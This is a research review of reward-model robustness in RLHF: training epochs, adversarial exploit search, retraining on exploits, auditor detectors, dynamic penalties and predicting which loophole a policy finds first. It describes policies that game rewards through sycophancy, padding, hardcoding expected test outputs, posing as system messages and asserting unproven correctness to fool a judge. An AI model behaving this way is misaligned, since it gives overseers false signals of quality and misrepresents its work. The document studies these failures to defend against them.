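Robust overfitting in classifiers appears over many passes through the same data, so the closest parallel would be a reward model that becomes easier to exploit as it trains for more epochs. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy or loss on ordinary comparisons instead, and their results conflict.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, describes a 6-billion-parameter reward model that quickly overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, with an obvious rise in validation loss. Cohere had a similar experience with *Command A*. By contrast, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant drop in accuracy on held-out comparisons even after five epochs, although the reward models used to train policies in that paper were usually trained for only one or two.

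Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for stopping early. They prove that in a simple setting where each response has its own score, a single gradient step moves that score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. Suppose a response wins 730 of 1,000 comparisons with one rival but loses its only comparison with a second rival because of a wrong label. Its net total is 459, and the second rival's is 1. One step therefore ranks the response far above the second rival, whereas full training would rank it far below.

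Stopping very early limits the damage from a wrong label but also leaves a rare exploit almost uncorrected. After one step, an exploit that has lost a single comparison scores barely below a response that the model has never seen. As a different safeguard, Cohere set the target probability for its most reliable comparisons at 0.999 instead of 1, so the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 6.9 and rises if they move further apart.

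When the data change from round to round, a fixed number of epochs may not suit every round. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a reward model that trains in each round until its training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. This rule adapts to the amount of data, but training loss can't show whether the model has become less robust on new responses.

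Of the studies covered here, only Gao and colleagues directly tested whether the number of epochs affects resistance to optimization. With 2,000 comparisons, training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score after optimization, but training for one epoch on 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially. As with classifiers, new data helped more than repetition. But the reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing. Their validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch and 0.684 after four, against 0.693 for random guessing, so they may have had too little robustness for extra epochs to reduce.

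Validation loss may also be a poor guide to when to stop training. Across many model and dataset sizes, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust. Coste and colleagues compared five reward models that differed only in random seed. Optimizing against the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, but optimizing against some with lower losses did. Large differences in validation loss may still be informative, but small differences between neighbouring checkpoints probably aren't. To choose a checkpoint for robustness, developers would have to optimize a policy, or at least run best-of-n sampling, against several checkpoints from the same run and compare the true quality of the results.

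## Retraining on discovered exploits and then training a policy again

Three groups have deliberately collected exploits, retrained a reward model on them and then trained a new policy against it. In two studies, the new policy exploited the retrained reward model later or less often than the original. In the third, overoptimization returned. These results conflict less than they seem to, because retraining can delay exploitation by removing the exploits a policy would have found first, even if the reward model doesn't become robust in general.

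### An attacker rewarded for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues trained their attacking policy to find responses on which two reward models disagree. If the reward model under attack rates a response well and the other one rates it very badly, the response is probably an exploit. The attacking policy's reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

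R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the other reward model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the average score the attacked model gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. λ was between 8 and 12, and C is a constant large enough that scoring below T(x) is the worst outcome.

Suppose λ is 10, C is 25 and T(x) is 0. A response that scores 0.5 from the first model and −2 from the second earns a reward of 20.5. An excellent response that scores 1.5 from both earns −13.5. A response that scores −0.3 from the first model earns −25.3, whatever the second model's score. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the first model rates slightly above average and the second rates far below it.

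In a simulation with a gold reward model, this attack succeeded on 93% of the training prompts. A response counted as a success if the first model scored it above average while the gold model scored it far below ordinary responses. With equal weights on the two reward models, the success rate fell to 16%, because the attacker could earn a high reward from responses that both models scored highly but one scored higher. Without the threshold T(x), the success rate fell to zero.

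Disagreement between the two models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses but −0.70 among the attacker's responses, where the models disagreed much more. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only responses whose disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

Like an ensemble, this method can't catch an exploit that both reward models overrate.

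### Two rounds of attack and retraining

In each round, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 exploit pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and added the exploits they found to the dataset. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded.

The failed attack alone is weak evidence of general robustness. Bukharin and colleagues used the same attack method to train and test the reward model, and the remaining exploits may have been ones on which the two models agreed.

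Training an ordinary policy was a better test, since such a policy is rewarded only for a high score, not for disagreement. With a conventional reward model trained on human preferences, the policy peaked after about 80 steps. With the retrained reward model, it remained better than the model it started from for two to three times as many steps. In the simulation, retraining raised the highest gold score only slightly, and its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards.

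Some of this gain may have come from transfer between kinds of exploit. In the simulation, an ordinary policy trained for three times the optimal number of steps rarely produced the kind of response the attacker found. Its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. If retraining on the attacker's cruder exploits protects a reward model against these quirks, the model has learned something more general. But Bukharin and colleagues didn't categorize the exploits that the ordinary policies eventually found, so the delay could also mean that retraining removed the easiest exploits to reach.

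Part of the benefit also comes without using exploits. RRM, one of the comparison methods, trains a reward model to prefer a response to the given prompt over a random response to another prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found it quite effective, though policy training was still much more stable with the exploit pairs.

Adding more than about 1,000 exploit pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on exploits that were too similar. This is plausible, since their attacks on public reward models tended to find one characteristic weakness in each model, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. Thousands of pairs may therefore have contained little more information than a few hundred. But the experiment measured the quality of the policy, not the reward model's accuracy on stored and new exploits. Too many similar pairs could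 also have taught the reward model a crude rule that lowered its scores for good responses.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), adding discovered failures equal to only 5% of the training examples also made a reward model more robust to altered responses, and policies trained with it did at least as well as before. The paper doesn't claim that the reward model became robust to every kind of alteration.

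Two rounds of attack and retraining tripled the compute for the whole process, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, mostly because of the two searches for exploits.

### Retraining compared with a separate detector

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector, the Auditor, to recognize exploits and left the reward model unchanged. For comparison, they also retrained a reward model on the same exploits.

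The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. An attacking policy, the Hacker, is trained to get a high score without being detected. Its reward is the reward model's score plus half the logarithm of A, minus a KL penalty. The logarithm term lowers the Hacker's reward by 0.05 points when A is 90% and by 1.15 points when A is 10%.

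Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good, so Beigi and colleagues chose training examples for the Auditor by a suspicion score,

$$S = (1 - c)\,G$$

A response is suspicious if it scores very highly but has little in common with what people preferred. G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. c measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's activations. For example, if the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 3, then G is 1. If c is 0.2, the suspicion score is 0.8.

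Two further techniques kept the contest stable. One was a replay buffer of 1,000 suspicious responses from the Hacker that the Auditor had failed to detect. The Auditor trained on a mixture of these and new responses so that it wouldn't forget old exploits while learning to detect new ones. The buffer's size affected the final policy's rate of code gaming, which means passing visible tests without solving the task, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. Shrinking the buffer to 250 responses raised this rate from 18.4% to 25.0%, while doubling the buffer to 2,000 hardly helped.

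The Hacker also trained against an exponential moving average of the Auditor's weights, with a decay rate of 0.995. This is the same calculation as weight averaging in classifiers, but its purpose here is to give the Hacker a target that changes slowly, so that the Hacker doesn't adapt to temporary features of the Auditor. With a decay rate of 0.990, code gaming rose to 21.5%.

When they trained the final policy, Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by the Auditor's score raised to the power of 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model barely distinguished genuine responses from exploits, giving them average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With an exponent of 2, a genuine response with these average scores would receive a reward of 0.72, and an exploit would receive 0.04.

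The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Bukharin and colleagues' method | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
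| Summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's exploits removed 73% of the increase in sycophancy caused by reinforcement learning, 79% of the increase in length and 46% of the increase in code gaming. It also reduced helpfulness by almost 9 points, a loss that the Auditor mostly avoided.

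Instance memorization again probably doesn't explain the results, because the new policy wrote its own responses. But the results don't show whether the retrained reward model learned to resist specific kinds of exploits or became more robust in general. The Hacker's exploits came from the same three areas as the tests, so the reward model was never tested on a kind of exploit that was missing from its retraining data.

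### Do policies route around a one-time fix?

Beigi and colleagues explain the Auditor's advantage by calling a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". If that is the reason, exploitation should be rare early in training against the retrained reward model and become more common later. But the paper reports results for that model only at the end of training, and its comparisons over time cover only the original reward model and the Auditor.

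The Auditor was also fixed while the final policy trained. Beigi and colleagues call its protection continuous because it checks every response, but a retrained reward model also scores every response. If policies could always learn to evade a fixed defence, this one should have learned to evade the Auditor.

Other differences could explain the gap equally well. The Auditor can cancel almost all of a response's reward, whereas retraining may lower an exploit's score but leave it high enough that the policy still benefits from using it. The Auditor was also trained with an objective designed to separate genuine responses from exploits. The 32.3% rate of code gaming could therefore come from known exploits that the retrained reward model still overrated. To test the claim, researchers would have to save the policy's responses throughout training and check whether known exploits disappear and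 new ones replace them.

Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor, but not the retrained reward model, on kinds of exploit that it hadn't been trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced average summary length from 347 to 178 tokens, almost as much as one trained on length (162). It reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for an Auditor trained on code. Protection therefore transferred well from sycophancy to excessive length but much less well to code gaming, which resembles the pattern in tests of other kinds of attack.

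### Fifteen thousand exploit pairs in a counseling model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of retraining in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to write a counselor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' judgments. They measured quality with MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

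When the policy was trained against the original reward model, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while its reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a separate creative-writing experiment, eventually almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, penalizes such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model looks through 32 recent responses for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and may write a description of one new behaviour to penalize. A second language model then checks every response for the behaviours on the list. The reward becomes

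$$r_t(x,y) = R(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where B_t is the current list and h_j is 1 if the response shows behaviour j and 0 otherwise. A reply with a reward of 1.2 that shows two listed behaviours gets 0.2. A behaviour leaves the list once none of the checked responses show it. With these penalties, MindEval peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.80 at the end. The model that wrote the penalties also rated the conversations, but two other models confirmed the advantage.

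By the end of the run, Dynalize had described 20 behaviours and collected many responses that showed them. Baldo and colleagues used both to retrain the reward model. Each new training pair contained a preferred reply that showed none of the 20 behaviours and scored highly under the original reward model, and a rejected reply to the same conversation that showed at least one. About 15,000 of these pairs made up a third of the enlarged training set.

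Retraining hardly changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a new policy was trained against the retrained model, the policy's reward kept rising while its MindEval score rose and then fell, as before.

The stable test accuracy shows that the new pairs did no obvious harm to ordinary judgments. To find out whether the reward model learned to mark down the 20 behaviours, Baldo and colleagues would have needed to measure its accuracy on exploit pairs from held-out conversations.

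### How different were the new exploits?

When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize again with the retrained reward model, it described 15 behaviours, which they call "mostly different" from the original 20. If the reward model had memorized only the replies in its training data, the old behaviours should still have earned high scores in new replies, and most should have returned. The changed list therefore suggests exploit-specific learning.

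The two lists overlap more than "mostly different" implies. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both. At least five other new entries closely match old ones, including restating the patient's words before asking a question, explaining the clinical reasons at length and offering answers as a menu of options. Only about five of the 15 new entries have no clear counterpart on the original list.

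Some of the overlap may come from the search itself. The instructions to the model that wrote the penalties listed "length inflation" and "stacking multiple questions" as typical examples of reward hacking, so the model may have reported these behaviours even if they had become rare.

Some of the difference may also be unrelated to retraining. Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize again with the original reward model, this time on conversations with several replies from the policy. The new list overlapped only partly with the first, so the list can change without retraining. This is not a clean comparison, because the setting changed. A second run in the original setting, with the original reward model and a new random seed, would show how much two lists normally differ.

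The most revealing new behaviour is extreme brevity, in replies such as "Night." or "Talk soon." Most of the original 20 behaviours involved padding, so the rejected replies in the new pairs were probably longer on average than the preferred ones. The reward model may have learned to prefer short replies in general, which the policy then exploited. If so, the reward model learned an overly broad rule instead of memorizing examples, and retraining it created a new exploit.

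The evidence favours the view that the retrained reward model learned about specific exploits, and that it only partly corrected some of the old ones. This evidence comes from one domain and one round of retraining, with labels written by language models. It can't show whether a second round would have helped, or whether reward models retrained on other tasks would fail in the same way.

### Predicting the next exploit

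A reward model has many weaknesses, but a policy usually exploits only a few of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) showed that the first weakness a policy exploits can be predicted before training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. They studied 14 kinds of exploit, such as answering with a single "{" or asserting that the answer is correct.

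A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the exposure of an exploit as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where N is the number of responses per training step, p the share of responses in which the untrained policy uses the exploit, and a the share of those responses that the judge accepts. N was 256 in their experiments.

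In one run, the policy pretended to be a system message in 1.87% of responses, and the judge accepted this 30% of the time. It claimed without proof that its answer was correct in 1.40% of responses, and the judge accepted that 90% of the time. The judge therefore rewarded 1.4 responses per step with fake system messages and 3.2 with unsupported claims. The policy exploited the unsupported claims first, although it made them less often at the start.

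Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The time until exploitation began was roughly proportional to 1/exposure. According to the fitted relationship, exploitation begins after about 67 steps for an exploit with an exposure of 4 and after about 138 steps for one with an exposure of 2.

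This explains why a new exploit appears after a repair. Retraining lowers the reward for known exploits, but the new policy usually starts from the same weights and has the same tendencies. The remaining exploit with the highest exposure is the next to become common. How long the repair delays this depends on the gap in exposure between the old exploit and the new one.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by blocking one exploit completely, which is what perfect exploit-specific learning would do. In two runs, they blocked the exploit that had appeared first. Another exploit replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often. That didn't change which exploit appeared first, because the policy rarely produced the blocked one.

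New exploits can also emerge within a single run. The training method, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt, so an exploit spreads only if it scores above the average for that prompt. Once the first exploit dominates, another can replace it if the judge accepts the new one more often. In one run, a second exploit began spreading rapidly 10 steps after the first. A developer who stopped training at the first exploit and retrained on it would have missed the second.

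Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found a similar pattern in simulated systems of regulations, such as drug patent law. Whenever a policy found a loophole, they added a written rule to close it. In five systems followed for 100 rounds, the policy kept finding new loopholes until the end. Some later strategies used the same trick while complying with the wording of the new rule. Although the researchers did not update a learned reward model, their results show how a narrow repair can leave the underlying weakness in place.

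Lyu and colleagues tested a small policy with exploits planted in its fine-tuning data. Without planting, the exploits appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, far too rarely to spread. The judge also gave yes-or-no decisions, while a reward model gives graded scores. The formula may therefore not predict exact timings in other settings, but the mechanism doesn't depend on these details.

### Why retraining seemed to work in one study and fail in another

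Bukharin and colleagues' success is compatible with Baldo and colleagues' failure because the two studies tested different things. Bukharin and colleagues measured how long a policy could train before reward hacking outweighed its gains, while Baldo and colleagues checked whether quality still declined within 200 steps. A reward model that delays exploitation could pass the first test and fail the second. Baldo and colleagues don't say how much later the decline began with the retrained reward model, if it was later at all.

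Given Lyu and colleagues' relationship, retraining could delay exploitation two- to threefold without making the reward model generally robust. This would happen if the easiest remaining exploit had a third to a half of the exposure of the easiest one before retraining. Removing a few exploits gains much less time if many others have similar exposures. That may have been the case in the counseling experiment, where the policy could pad its responses in many ways.

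The two studies also differed in how they retrained:

| | Bukharin and colleagues | Baldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the exploits | A policy trained to attack the reward model | Responses from a policy in ordinary training |
| Examples | Missing punctuation, gibberish, repeating the prompt | Stacked questions, padding, filler |
| Had to outscore the preferred response originally | Yes | No |
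| Exploit pairs | About 1,000 per round | About 15,000 |
| Rounds | 2 | 1 |

The scoring requirement may matter more than the number of pairs. It ensured that each of Bukharin and colleagues' pairs corrected a mistake. Baldo and colleagues required only that the preferred reply have a high score and the rejected reply show a listed behaviour. The original reward model probably ranked many of those pairs correctly already, and such pairs have little influence on training. Their 15,000 pairs may therefore have corrected far fewer than 15,000 mistakes.

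Whether retraining helps also depends on the kind of exploit. Gibberish is bad in any reply, but opening with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it, and a reward model that scores each reply separately can't detect this. Much of the decline in the counseling experiment was of this kind. MindEval's rating for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 at the policy's best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, the largest drop of its five ratings. Adding more exploit pairs may not fix this, since even a slight preference for "Okay" can lead a policy to use it in almost every reply.

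This can't be the whole explanation, however. In the experiment with longer conversations, the original reward model could see the policy's earlier replies, and quality still declined.

### Correcting rewards while the policy trains

If each repair exposes another exploit, developers could keep correcting the reward during training. Baldo and colleagues found that even with a retrained reward model, a policy trained with Dynalize's penalties to correct the reward scored higher on MindEval than one trained without them.

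Another option is to update the reward model during policy training, as *Cooper* (2025) did on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward jumped to nearly its maximum. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, accuracy reached 58.05% and the reward stayed around 0.5. The fixed reward model had never been retrained on exploits, so the experiment shows that updating is better than no retraining, but doesn't test whether it is better than a single round of retraining.

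Wang and colleagues warn that continual updates can lead a policy and reward model to settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside evidence. The reward model would then appear stable because it had stopped penalizing the policy's exploits. Dynalize gets outside evidence from a separate language model, but it can penalize an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it.
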